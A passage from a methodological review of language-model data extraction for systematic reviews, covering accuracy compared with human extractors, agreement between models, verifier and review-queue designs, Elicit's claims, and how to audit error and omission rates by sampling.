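| Models disagreed | 49 | 41%, 50% | 27%, 41% |
| Agreed after criticism | 25 | 76% | 8.3% |
| Still disagreed | 24 | 18%, 45% | 56%, 48% |

Disagreement was a good warning sign, since each model was wrong at least half the time when the two differed. But about 6% of the values they agreed on, roughly 20 fields, were also wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, they would have coincided in only about four of the 391 fields. GPT-4 Turbo made around 50 errors, so a reviewer who checked only disagreements would have missed about two-fifths of them.

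Most of the errors in fields where the models agreed were probably omissions. Precision in those fields was 100% and recall was 92%, which suggests that the models rarely invented the same value but sometimes both missed one that was there. Two models are unlikely to invent the same number, but they give the same blank whenever both overlook a value. Agreement on "not reported" is therefore less trustworthy than agreement on a specific number.

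Khan and colleagues present the drop in hallucinations, from about 2.5% to 0.25%, as a benefit of collaboration. The lower figure covers only the 87% of fields on which the models agreed, and these were presumably the easier ones. The remaining hallucinations are in the other 13%, where a person still has to deal with them. The article's main text doesn't define hallucination, so the reported rates may include some misattributed values. With only 49 disagreements, the rates for those fields are very uncertain (the confidence interval for the 27% is 6% to 47%).

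Letting the models criticise each other's answers cut the number of disagreements from 49 to 24. But 24% of the newly agreed answers were incorrect, so about six wrong values left the review queue. Agreement that two models reach after seeing each other's answers is weaker evidence than agreement they reach separately, so a reviewer should keep those fields in the queue, perhaps with the revised answer shown first.

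The two routes weren't fully separate, because both models read text from the same PDF converter and GPT-4 Turbo put both sets of answers into their final format. An error at either stage could have appeared in both readings.

### Agreement means less for harder fields

A newer and larger test found that the value of agreement depends heavily on the field. Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), in *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other*, compared answers from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Sonar Pro on 22 items from each of 91 articles about AI in brain imaging. They sorted the items by difficulty before the analysis. The table shows how often the most common answer exactly matched the experts' reference standard:

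| Difficulty of the item | All four models agreed | Three of four agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 96.6% of 524 | 83.5% of 85 |
| Medium | 73.2% of 365 | 56.8% of 155 |
| High | 38.1% of 21 | 16.7% of 90 |

Under exact matching, most of the unanimous answers on the hardest items, which concerned research methods, were wrong, although there were only 21 such answers. Exact matching understates accuracy, because 86 of the 129 unanimous answers that failed to match had the same meaning as the reference in different words. With those counted as correct, 95.3% of all unanimous answers were right. Sanlier and colleagues don't report the corrected figure by difficulty, so differences in wording may explain part of the gap between easy and hard items.

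Wording also creates false disagreements. In 345 cases all four answers differed, but in 96% of these at least one had the same meaning as the reference. Young and colleagues found that their models named the same brain target in only 48.6% of comparisons when the text had to match exactly, but in 93.9% when terms such as "M1" and "primary motor cortex" were treated as equal. A program that compares raw text would flag many synonyms for review, so it should first standardise units, abbreviations and number formats. Fields with closed lists of answers avoid most of the problem.

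Sanlier and colleagues also simulated several ways of dividing the work:

- **Accept every unanimous answer.** This removes 46% of the items from human review, but 14.2% of the accepted answers don't match the reference exactly (4.7% if meaning counts).
- **Accept any answer that three models share.** This removes 62%, but the mismatch rate rises to 23.0%.
- **Accept only unanimous answers on easy items.** This removes 26%, with a mismatch rate of 3.4%.
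- **Accept unanimous answers and quickly check those that three models share.** This cuts the reviewer's effort by about 59%.

The 59% rests on an assumption that a quick check takes a fifth of the effort of a full one, not on measured time. The study also provides little evidence about fabrication, because its reference standard had no category for information that an article doesn't report, and the analysis left out the eight items for which all four models answered "not reported".

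*Beyond human gold standards* reports the same trade-off for models that classified abstracts and extracted sample sizes. As more models had to agree, the accuracy of the agreed answers rose to nearly 100%, but fewer abstracts reached agreement.

### One model five times, or five models once

Running one model several times takes less work than setting up several models. Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) tried both in *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*. They first had seven models extract measurements of how calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein from 18 articles, five times each. On average, a model got 76.4% of the values right in all five runs and 4.4% wrong in all five, and the other 19.2% changed between right and wrong. Repeated runs can expose the values that changed, some of which may reflect an ambiguous article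 or field, but not the 4.4% that were wrong every time.

In a second test, the models judged whether ten articles on lab-grown brain tissue met 23 reporting criteria. The researchers compared the results with the judgements on which two human reviewers agreed. When all five runs of a model gave the same answer, that answer matched the reviewers' in 93.2% of cases. When the runs split four to one, the majority answer matched in 65.0% of cases. When they split three to two, it matched in 55.2%, little better than chance for a yes-or-no question.

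A majority vote of five different models agreed with the reviewers 93.3% of the time, compared with 89.2% for five runs of one model. One would expect this if different models share fewer errors than repeated runs do. But the difference is only about four percentage points, and the test used ten hand-picked articles and yes-or-no answers rather than numbers.

Comparing models can also reveal errors in the human data. In the calcium test, nearly all the models disagreed with the published dataset on some values, and Romanov and colleagues found that the dataset was wrong because of errors such as an incorrect conversion factor. When several models agree with each other but not with a human extractor, a reviewer should check the article before correcting either side.

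### EviSearch, a system built around second readings

EviSearch, Ahuja and colleagues' system for prostate cancer trials, fills in its 133 fields in four steps:

1. Two agents (models that can use tools such as search) extract every field separately. They have access to the article in different ways.
2. A third agent, the reconciler, makes its own extraction and then compares the two others. It accepts unanimous values. Where they differ, it reads the pages they cite and decides.
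3. A verifier receives the cited pages and has to work out its own answer before comparing it with the proposed value.
4. The system puts fields on which the agents disagreed into a queue for a person.

Clicking on a value opens the PDF at the highlighted passage or, for a computed value, at the numbers used to compute it. If a value came from a figure, or from a calculation that the agent didn't write down, the page opens without a highlight. The queue also shows the three candidate values and the verifier's answer, so the reviewer can settle most cases without searching the article. Some take only a glance, such as one where the agents disagree over whether a treatment was "ADT" (a hormone therapy) or "ADT alone".

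Ahuja and colleagues tested the system on prostate cancer trials that clinicians had annotated. Claude Opus 5 compared each value with the clinicians' answer, without knowing which system had produced it, and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1 separately for correctness and completeness. The scoring rules accepted small rounding differences and treated "No" and a blank as the same answer in yes-or-no fields, so a "No" that an agent invented for something the article never mentions would not have counted as an error. An audit found that 0.8% of the reference values contradicted their source pages, and the researchers left these unchanged.

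Every value in the finished table had a page reference, and the verifier reproduced 98.9% of them. Yet accuracy was only 91.70%. There are several reasons why both can be true:

- All the agents run on the same model, so the verifier can repeat an agent's mistake.
- The verifier reads only the cited pages. If an agent has cited a table of results for the wrong population, the verifier can reproduce the number perfectly.
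- A field that the system wrongly left empty has no value to reproduce, but it lowers the accuracy score.
- An incomplete value can match its page and still lose half a point.

### What to do with values that the verifier can't reproduce

Ahuja and colleagues let the verifier remove the values it couldn't reproduce. This removed values from 2.1% of all fields, and 53% of the removed values were correct. The verifier's objections also led to corrections in 0.26% of fields but introduced errors in 0.34%, so the table got slightly worse.

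In another version, the reconciler sees the verifier's answer but can reject it. A value that the verifier can't reproduce can stay in the table with a warning, and a person then reviews it. Corrections rose to 0.38% of fields, while new errors stayed at 0.34%. (The paper describes this as twice as many corrections, but the figures show an increase of about half.) The net gain is 0.04% of fields, or about one field in every 19 trials. The verifier therefore does little to correct the table automatically and is mainly useful for marking fields for review.

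### How many errors the queue catches

The queue contained 15.6% of the fields, and 27% of those were wrong. They accounted for 40% of all the errors. From these figures one can work out how many errors remained elsewhere:

```
Wrong and in the queue:       15.6% × 27%   = 4.2% of all fields
Wrong anywhere in the table:  4.2% ÷ 40%    = 10.5% of all fields
Wrong and outside the queue:  10.5% − 4.2%  = 6.3% of all fields
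```

The 10.5% is higher than the 8.3% implied by an accuracy of 91.70%, because partly correct values contain an error but lose only part of a point.

For one trial with 133 fields, the reviewer would receive about 21, of which five or six would be wrong. Another eight wrong fields would be among the 112 that nobody reviewed. Errors are three to four times as common in the review queue as outside it (27% against 7.5%), but the queue still misses most of them because the agents agreed on those fields.

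According to Ahuja and colleagues, reviewing the queue would raise accuracy to 95.22%. No reviewer took part in this test, so the figure assumes that a person would correct every wrong value in the queue and leave every correct one unchanged. If the reviewer missed a fifth of the queued errors, accuracy would be about 94.5%.

They also compared the queue with a simpler plan, in which a reviewer takes the output of the best single agent and checks the same number of fields at random. That would give 93.47%, 1.75 points less than the queue. This implies that the single agent scored about 92.3% on its own, slightly better than the full system before review. The extra agents therefore gave the reviewer a better idea of where to look but didn't make the table more accurate before review, and they required running several extractions for every article.

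## How accurate model extraction is when compared with human extraction

An imperfect model can still be useful in a systematic review, because the people it would replace also make mistakes. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared model and human extraction within six ongoing systematic reviews, which together yielded 9,341 data items from 63 studies.

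Two teams extracted the data separately. In the first, one person extracted the data and another checked it. In the second, Claude 2.1, Claude 3 Opus or Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the data and a person checked it. Anthropic has long since replaced all three models.

*Opportunities and Challenges for Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* (Gartlehner, 2024) described the scoring while the study was still running. An adjudicator who didn't know which team had produced which table compared the two, checked any differences against the article, and decided who had made an error and how serious it was. A second adjudicator reviewed the differences, and a third settled any disagreements. Major errors were those that seriously compromised the data and could lead to wrong conclusions if uncorrected.

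| Measure | Model, checked by a person | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Sensitivity | 89.4% | 86.5% |
| Positive predictive value | 99.2% | 98.9% |
| Incorrect items | 9.0% | 11.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The average study had 148 items, so the model-assisted table contained about 13 errors per study and the human one about 16. Roughly four of the errors in each were major. Omissions were the most common error in both. The model saved a median of 41 minutes per study, although the teams had trouble tracking their time consistently.

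These figures are for a model and a human checker working together, so they don't show how many errors the model made before the check or how many of those the checker caught.

The two-point advantage is also less certain than it looks, because the confidence intervals (90.4–91.6% and 88.3–89.6%) are as narrow as if all 9,341 items were independent, and one confusing article can cause many errors. In preliminary results from two of the reviews, error rates varied far more by topic than by method. They were 5.5% with the model and 6.5% without it in a review on preventing mental disorders in young people, and 13.6% and 15.4% in a review on care for bereaved people. In the bereavement review, the model-assisted tables had slightly more major errors (3.9% against 3.4%).

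The preprint *AI-Assisted Data Extraction with a Large Language Model* concluded that a model can improve accuracy. The journal version concluded only that a model may be a viable and more efficient alternative, which fits the evidence better.

The two teams' tables matched for 77.2% of items. If all the errors were among the other 22.8%, then at least 2.8% of all items differed even though neither team was wrong (22.8 − 9.0 − 11.0). This can happen when a vague field definition lets one team extract the intention-to-treat result and the other the per-protocol result. Errors that both teams made would have gone uncounted.

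A positive predictive value of 99.2% is compatible with an error rate of 9.0% if nearly all the errors counted as false negatives. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a similar study, counts both wrong values and omissions as false negatives. It counts a value as a false positive only if the article lacks the item for which the value was entered. Under that rule, a positive predictive value of 99.2% would not mean that 99.2% of the entered values were right.

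### The earlier test on ten trials

The six-review study followed a much smaller one, which people still cite for its 96% accuracy figure. According to Gartlehner, Claude 2 extracted 16 items from each of ten open-access drug trials and made six errors in 160 items. Four were omissions, one was a rounding error in a standard deviation, and one was a major error in which the model gave the wrong dosing and made-up data for a treatment group.

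The test provides little evidence about fabrication, because only three of the 160 items were missing from the articles. Claude 2 correctly reported all three as absent, but a model that invented a value half the time would still have a one-in-eight chance of doing the same. Gartlehner lists this as a limitation, along with the choice of well-reported drug trials and the involvement of data scientists, whom most review teams don't have.

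The human reference standard contained more errors than the model's output. Claude's answers revealed 21 minor mistakes in it, including a standard deviation recorded as 1.1 instead of 11.1. That error was harmless because it concerned how long patients had been ill, but the same error in an outcome field would have given the trial far too much weight in a meta-analysis.

Four weeks later, the researchers ran the same prompts on the same articles. The error rate was similar, and 93.4% of the answers matched those from the first run. However, all except one of the errors were in different places, so a reviewer can't use errors from one run to predict which fields will be wrong in the next.

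### Descriptive fields and numerical results

Both of these studies report accuracy over all fields combined. Several others report it separately for descriptive fields, such as study design and participants, and for the results that go into a meta-analysis. Models generally do worse on the results.

Li and colleagues, whose count of errors consisted mostly of omissions, tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3 on 58 trials. Two trained staff built the reference standard from the trial reports, with help from medical experts. When the models did extract a statistical result, it was usually right, with precision typically above 75%. But their recall varied widely:

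| Type of field | Recall across models and prompts |
|---|---|
| Study information, such as population and eligibility | 52–84% |
| Quality assessment, such as blinding | 70–78% |
| Statistical results | 21–76% |

Prompts that named the outcomes of interest in each medical field raised recall by an average of 14.8 percentage points and lowered precision by only 0.8. Asking a model to review its own answers raised recall by just 1.8 points. This suggests that the models often missed values because the prompts didn't specify them, and that rereading with the same vague instructions helped little.

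Oami and colleagues found a similar gap in the 36 studies for the Japanese sepsis guideline. These are the shares of entries without errors, averaged over three sessions with the basic prompt:

| Model | Background fields | Outcome fields |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.4% | 80.7% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 81.6% | 64.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.2% | 27.8% |

The scoring exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a background entry counted as error-free if about 80% of its information was right, while the numbers in an outcome field had to be exact. For outcomes, a wrong number of events or patients was a major error and a rounding difference was a minor one.

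The outcome scores were also unstable. When the researchers asked Gemini to find problems in its answer and improve it, its score rose from 27.8% to 63.0%. Depending on the model, only 45–66% of outcome entries were consistent across the three sessions. A score from a single session could therefore be misleading for any of these models.

Newer models do better but are still less accurate than human extraction. In its developers' test on five trials of cognitive behavioural therapy for insomnia, an open-source extraction system got 68.8% of text fields and 60.4% of numeric fields right with GPT-4o, and 81.7% and 74.2% with o3, a later OpenAI model. The developers still judged numeric extraction inadequate. Five trials is a very small sample, and some of the reference values may have come from the trials' investigators rather than the articles, in which case no model could have found them.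 OpenAI has since replaced both models.

The difficulty extends beyond numbers. In *Artificial Intelligence-Supported Evidence Synthesis*, a case study on smart infusion pumps, model extraction agreed closely with manual extraction on structured fields but less closely on complex fields that needed interpretation.

### Elicit and its 1.0% hallucination rate

Elicit is a commercial tool that uses language models to search for studies, screen them and extract their data. Bianchi, Hirt and colleagues (2025), in *Data Extractions Using a Large Language Model (Elicit) and Human Reviewers*, tested it in August and September 2024 on 20 randomised trials. They compared its output with summaries on a German-language nursing platform, where one person extracts the data and another checks them. The table shows the number of trials in each category:

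| Field | More than the human | Equal | Partly equal | Different or wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study objectives | 3 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Sample characteristics | 9 | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Participant count | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Study design | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Interventions | 1 | 2 | 14 | 3 |
| Outcome measured | 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Intervention effects | 1 | 0 | 19 | 0 |

"More" means Elicit added correct information that the human left out, and "partly equal" means Elicit missed something important. Only 4.3% of Elicit's entries were different or wrong, but its account of the treatment effect was incomplete in 19 of the 20 trials. Nearly half of the "more" entries are for study design, an easy field. Bianchi and colleagues also question whether reviewers needed all the extra detail.

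Their results may understate what Elicit can do now. At the time, it couldn't read figures, and five of the trials presented data in charts, graphs or tables. The company added table extraction in early 2025.

In *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues compared data extracted by Elicit and ChatGPT with data extracted by two people. Precision, recall and F1 were all between 88.8% and 92.2%. They also found seven "confabulations", which made up 4% of the extracted data. They suggest that such a tool do the second extraction, and that the second human reviewer compare its output with the first reviewer's and resolve the differences.

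*Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi automated second reviewer* (2025) compared Elicit with human reviewers, using a consensus as the reference standard. Elicit was right on 81.4% of 602 data points from 43 studies, and the human reviewers on 86.7%. The researchers report that the difference was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the two are equally accurate. If the 602 points were independent, a gap of this size would be significant (p ≈ 0.01), so the test presumably allowed for points from the same study being related, or compared something else.

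Elicit's own figures are much better. It advertises a hallucination rate of 1.0% across 5,100 data points, which it says matched experienced human reviewers in a "randomized noninferiority trial (preprint)". The announcement doesn't identify the researchers or define hallucination. It also omits the trial's margin, which matters because a noninferiority trial tests whether one method is worse than another by more than a chosen amount.

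The 1.0% figure may come from a February 2026 preprint described in IntuitionLabs' *Elicit AI Data Extraction Guide for Clinical Papers* (2026). The preprint compared people using Elicit with people working alone on 50 randomised trials of treatments for chronic diseases. Using Elicit saved an average of 25 minutes, based on times the participants reported. Neither company links the preprint to the 1.0% figure, so it is unclear who ran the trial behind it. If the figure does come from this preprint, it describes tables that people made with Elicit's help, and Elicit's rate on its own could be higher.

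Elicit also publicises an accuracy of 99.4%, based on 1,502 correct and nine incorrect extractions in an education review, not a medical one, by the German organisation VDI/VDE. For its current extraction models, the company reports 96% accuracy on methods, participants and interventions, which are mainly descriptive fields, but gives no figure for outcomes.

### A benchmark with data that the articles don't report

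Kravchuk, Rodas Garzaro and colleagues, in *End-to-End Reliability of Automated Systems for Diagnostic Evidence Extraction*, deliberately included missing data. They used eight articles about two urine tests for bladder cancer, the Uromonitor assay and cytology (examining cells under a microscope). For each test in each article, a system had to fill in a 2×2 table:

| | Cancer | No cancer |
|---|---|---|
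| **Test positive** | True positives | False positives |
| **Test negative** | False negatives | True negatives |

Eleven of the 16 tables could be completed from the articles and five could not. The prompt told the systems to use only absolute numbers that the article stated, and to answer "Not derivable" for the whole table if any cell was uncertain. Each system processed every table 20 times:

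| System | Completable tables with all four cells right | Numbers given for uncompletable tables |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 214 of 220 (97.3%) | 1 of 100 |
| MedNuggetizer | 213 of 220 (96.8%) | 0 of 100 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 208 of 220 (94.5%) | 0 of 100 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 201 of 220 (91.4%) | 0 of 100 |

MedNuggetizer is a tool for extracting medical evidence, and at least one of the researchers helped develop it.

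The systems fabricated an answer only once in 400 attempts, which is encouraging and shows that models can abstain reliably when the instructions are this clear. But the four systems each read the same five tables 20 times, and five tables are too few to show how often the systems would fabricate a value from a new article. The task also involved only four closely related numbers and one all-or-nothing decision about whether to answer, so it offered far fewer chances to guess than a form with 100 separate fields would.

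The wrong answers were concentrated in a few tables. Gemini got the cytology table from one article right in only seven of 20 runs, which accounts for 13 of its 19 failures. Six of ChatGPT's 12 failures came from a single Uromonitor table. Errors in the worst run changed a measure of the test's performance by 25 percentage points for every system except Claude, for which the largest change was 10.6 points.

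Four clinicians also extracted all 16 tables once each. Their results agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, while repeated runs of each system agreed 93.6–96.0% of the time. These agreement rates aren't a fair comparison of accuracy, because four people naturally differ more than 20 runs of one program.

### Results by type of field

The table lists the main comparisons. Unless otherwise noted, the figures are shares of correct entries, but each study defined "correct" in its own way.

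| Comparison | All fields | Descriptive fields | Numerical results | Correctly left blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gartlehner and colleagues, model and person | 91% | – | – | – |
| Gartlehner and colleagues, people only | 89% | – | – | – |
| Gartlehner, Claude 2 | 96% | – | – | 3 of 3 |
| Li and colleagues, recall | – | 52–84% | 21–76% | – |
| Oami and colleagues | – | 82–92% | 28–81% | – |
| Open-source system with o3 | 75% | 82% | 74% | 77% |
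| Bianchi and colleagues, equal to or more than the human | 50% | 15–100% | 60% (participants), 5% (effects) | – |
| Kravchuk and colleagues | – | – | 91–97% | 399 of 400 |

For the o3 system, the descriptive column covers all text fields and the numerical column all numeric fields, including numbers that aren't results.

The high scores in the last row come from both newer models and an easier task. Kravchuk and colleagues asked for four whole numbers from each table, whereas Li and colleagues asked for means, standard deviations, confidence intervals and adverse events, among other things. We therefore can't tell from these two studies how much of the improvement comes from the models.

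### Why headline accuracy figures differ

Overall accuracy depends heavily on how many easy fields are included. In the study by Oami and colleagues, each session had 504 background entries and 208 outcome entries. Pooling them would give Gemini 1.5 Pro an accuracy of about 72%, even though it got fewer than a third of the outcomes right. A reviewer planning a meta-analysis should look for the accuracy of the outcome fields, and be suspicious of an overall figure if the study doesn't report outcome accuracy separately.

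How omissions are counted can change the result just as much. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports a median accuracy of 100% for extracted data but a median completeness of 92%. The accuracy figure covers only what the system extracted, so a table with these scores would contain no wrong values but lack 8% of the data. Completeness was lower for studies with several subgroups, a lot of data or non-significant findings. Leaving out non-significant findings is a particular concern for a meta-analysis because it tends to make a treatment look more effective than it is.

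The discrepancy rate also depends on whether one counts studies or fields. *Effects of Low-Carbohydrate and Ketogenic Diets on Anaerobic Performance in Competitive Athletes* used Elicit to draft its extractions and found discrepancies with the human data in three of 15 studies. That is 20% of the studies but only about 0.9% of the fields.

Errors in the human reference standard can raise or lower a model's measured accuracy. Suppose the model and the reference are each wrong in 5% of fields. If the errors are in different fields, the two disagree on 10%, and the model appears to be 90% accurate when it is 95% accurate. If both give the same wrong value, it counts as correct, and the model appears more accurate than it is. Some researchers, including Oami and colleagues, correct the reference when a model's answer exposes a mistake, but this doesn't reveal shared errors.

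The fabrication rate is the hardest figure to find in these studies. A model can fabricate a value, in the strict sense, only where the article doesn't report one, so the rate should be a share of those fields. Elicit's advertised figure of 1.0% of 5,100 data points, or 51 hallucinations, is compatible with different fabrication rates. If all 51 were in fields the articles didn't report, the rate would be 10% with 510 such fields and 50% with 102.

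The open-source system shows how a test with few missing items can favour a method that fabricates. Its developers compared two ways of questioning GPT-4o. In the first, the model received the questions about all the fields at once. In the second, it received them in groups of four, and the program asked again about each field that the model had left blank. They tested both methods on a sample of insomnia trials and on the ten trials from Gartlehner's earlier study:

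| Measure | All at once | Groups of four, blanks asked again |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on Gartlehner's ten trials | 84.4% | 96.3% |
| Accuracy on the insomnia trials | 72.3% | 54.9% |
| Blank fields correctly left blank, insomnia trials | 70.4% | 2.8% |

On the ten trials, where only three items were missing, the second method matched Claude 2's score of 96.3%. On the insomnia trials, it filled in 97% of the fields that the human extractors had left blank. Some of these entries may have been genuine values that the people had missed or hadn't needed, but it is unlikely that nearly all of them were. A reviewer who saw only the first row would therefore have chosen the worse method. Asking again gave the model a second chance to find an overlooked value or invent one.

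### Newer models and the CESAR study

Most of these comparisons used models that are no longer current. Oami and colleagues ran their extractions in May and June 2024 and published the results in April 2026, by which time all three models had successors. The newest models in the comparisons above are Claude Opus 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, and their developers have since released models such as Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Users of commercial tools may not know which model they are testing. Elicit, for example, chooses the model for each task, so its performance can change even when the user changes nothing.

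Comparisons with human extractors are hard to find for models released in the second half of 2026. The closest evidence from trial articles is the test by Xie and colleagues described earlier, in which most of the results GPT-6.1 Terra extracted were correct, but it missed almost a third of those in the reference standard. A related benchmark, micro1's *realm pathology report*, tested models on summarising pathology reports. It penalised certain errors, most often diagnoses, classifications or recommendations that the report didn't support. GPT-6 Astra was penalised in 8.2% of the cases judged and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 29.8%. These rates don't apply directly to data extraction, because summarising a report leaves more room for additions than filling in a table. But they suggest that new models still make unsupported statements.

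In the 2026 protocol mentioned above, researchers plan a larger comparison that will test Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a human checker against two people on 100 randomised trials in children. Each trial has 70 items, of which the researchers count 44 as independent. They will also repeat some of the extractions after a week and a month, and test whether the model can find its own errors. Like the six-review study, the comparison will miss errors that both teams make in the same way, because the adjudicator will check only the items on which the teams differ. Anthropic has already released newer models than the one in the protocol.

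Cochrane is addressing this problem with a study that can add new tools as they appear. Tahmasebi and colleagues describe the study, CESAR (Cochrane Evaluation of (Semi-)Automated Review Methods), as an adaptive platform trial, a design that comes from drug research. A platform trial tests several treatments at once against a shared control group. Unlike in an ordinary trial, which compares a fixed set of treatments and then ends, investigators can drop treatments that perform badly and add new ones without starting again. In CESAR, the treatments are automated tools for systematic reviews.

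Testing five tools in five separate studies would require five sets of human extractions, while a platform could compare all five with one set as a shared control group. The tools would also be easier to compare with each other, because they would be tested on the same articles and fields and scored by the same rules, all of which differ across the comparisons available now.

Reviewers need such results. Tahmasebi and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews, health technology assessments and guidelines, in which 89% had used an automation tool, most often for screening. Many later abandoned a tool, and the main barrier was not knowing enough about how well it worked. The team presented CESAR's design in October 2026, and no results seem to have appeared yet.

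## How reviewers audit extracted values, and which errors they miss

Published accuracy figures come from other articles, other fields and often older models. A review team that wants to know the error rate in its own evidence table has to audit that table, which takes six steps:

1. Choose the fields that can change the pooled result. In the invented blood-pressure trial, these are the mean changes, their standard errors or standard deviations, and the number of people analysed in each group.
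2. Check every value that enters the main meta-analysis, and have a program draw a random sample from each of the other types of field.
3. Open the PDF at the cited passage. Compare the value and the quoted sentence with the printed page, including the headings and footnotes of any table.
4. Classify each error by kind and severity. One test of severity is to rerun the meta-analysis with the corrected value.
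5. Correct the value and look for the same mistake elsewhere. If one trial has a standard error in the field for the standard deviation, someone should check that field in all the trials.
6. Record who checked what.

Checking only a sample of values saves much more work in a table with over a hundred columns than in the main meta-analysis. Ten trials that each report events and participants for two groups give only 40 numbers, and one wrong number can change the result.

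The record of a check can be short. For a misattributed value in the invented trial, it could be:

```
Field:         Mean change in systolic pressure, drug group, week 12
Extracted:     −5.0 mmHg
Corrected:     −8.0 mmHg
Kind:          Misattributed (control group)
Severity:      Major (changes the pooled difference)
Checked by:    A. B., on page 6 of the PDF, 5 December 2026
Seen first:    The model's value
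```

If the team then improves the prompt and repeats the extraction, it needs a new sample, because the first one came from the old table. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service, applies the same principle when it tries out AI tools. According to *Guidance and plans for AI at NICE* (Sonabend-Friend, 2026), staff split the data, tune the model, and test it on independent data against measures they chose beforehand. They also compare it with human work and measure the time saved.

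### How many values to check

A sample without errors doesn't prove that the table has none. If a share p of the values is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen values are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the error rate is the p at which this probability falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n
```

The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is 2.996. For 50 values without an error, the bound is about 6%, and for 300 it is 1%. The bound rises with each error the checker finds:

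| Errors found | Upper bound, 50 values checked | Upper bound, 300 values checked |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.8% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 9.1% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 12.1% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 19.9% | 3.5% |

These figures assume the table is much larger than the sample. If a team checks 50 values from a table of 120 and finds no errors, the upper bound is five errors in the whole table, or 4.2%.

The team has to do this calculation separately for each type of field. Suppose a table has 600 descriptive values, 300 outcome values and 100 doses. A random sample of 60 values would contain about 18 outcome values. If all 60 were correct, the bound would be about 5% for the whole table but 15% for the outcome values, because the team has checked only 18 of them. Models usually make more errors in outcomes than in descriptions, so the overall figure could mislead the team about the values that matter most.

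It is better to take a larger share of the sample from the important fields and then weight the results:

| Type of field | Values in the table | Checked | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | 600 | 50 | 1 | 2% |
| Outcome | 300 | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| Dose | 100 | 50 | 2 | 4% |

The estimated error rate for the whole table is 60% × 2% + 30% × 8% + 10% × 4% = 4.0%. Dividing the 11 errors by the 200 checked values gives 5.5%, which is too high because the team checked outcomes more heavily.

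Reviewers can estimate a whole table's error rate only by checking a random sample of its values. Values that a program has flagged for review, as in EviSearch, are more likely to be wrong than the rest, so the error rate of either group alone doesn't apply to the whole table.

Errors also tend to cluster within articles, because one misread table can make every value from an article wrong. Dividing the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)r roughly corrects for this, where m is the number of values checked per article and r is the correlation between errors in the same article. With ten values from each of 30 articles and an r of 0.2 (an illustrative figure), the 300 values give about as much information as 107 independent ones. If none is wrong, the upper bound on the error rate is then 2.8%, rather than the 1% that 300 independent values would give. For the same number of checks, checking fewer values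 per article in more articles gives a better estimate.

All these bounds assume the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 70% of them, finding no errors in 50 values gives a bound of 8.3% instead of 5.8%. A team can estimate this detection rate by planting, say, 20 known errors in a copy of the table and counting how many the checker finds.

### What a checker can see in the quoted sentence

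Opening the PDF takes longer than reading the quotation stored beside a value, so a hurried checker may read only the quotation. For errors in the invented trial, that checker would see something like this:

| Kind of error | Entry | Quotation | How the entry looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated value | 0 bleeds in the drug group | None, or "Most side effects were mild" | Unsupported |
| Wrong group, with a label | −5.0 for the drug group | "−5.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the control group" | Wrong |
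| Wrong group, without a label | −5.0 for the drug group | "The mean change was −5.0 mmHg" | Right |
| Wrong time point | −6.1 for week 12 | "Pressure fell by 6.1 mmHg in the drug group" | Right |
| Transcription error | −0.8 for the drug group | "−8.0 mmHg (SE 1.2) in the drug group" | Wrong, if the checker compares the digits |
| PDF conversion error | 50 mg per dose | "50 mg twice daily", where the page has 5.0 mg | Right |
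| Unstated inference | 10 mg a day (correct) | "5 mg twice daily" | Wrong, until the checker does the sum |
| Omission | "Not reported" for the change in pressure | None | Nothing to check |

Fabricated values are often the easiest to catch by checking source sentences, because no sentence in the article supports them. Misattributed values can be harder to catch because they come from a real sentence, and the word that would reveal the mistake may be in a heading or the previous paragraph. A reviewer who opens the page can see that context and the dose as printed.

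Some fabricated values are harder to spot because the quoted sentence partly supports them. Suppose a model reports zero bleeds and quotes "No patient had a serious adverse event". This rules out major bleeds, which would count as serious, but not minor ones. A checker who considers only major bleeds might accept the value.

A reviewer who checks only the filled fields won't find omissions, which were the most common error in the tests by Li and colleagues and by Oami and colleagues. Such an audit could miss most of the errors. One remedy is to sample the fields marked "not reported" and search the article for each missing value, but this won't find a treatment group or outcome that has no row in the table.

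To find omitted values, someone has to read a random selection of articles in full and extract the data without seeing the model's output, because a missing group is hard to notice in a table that looks complete. If a reader does this for five of 40 articles and finds 60 outcome values, of which the model extracted 54, the estimated omission rate is 10%. Five articles are too few for a precise estimate, and the estimate excludes values that both the reader and the model missed.

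### What people do when they can see the sources

People may not look for an error even when it is visible. One reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output with too little checking. A related problem is anchoring, in which a number someone has already seen influences their own reading.

In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more detailed display of sources makes researchers more careful. Participants in research roles at NASA edited two texts that Gemini had drafted about four papers on Mars exploration. One text compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against possible criticism. Participants could question a chatbot about the papers as they worked.

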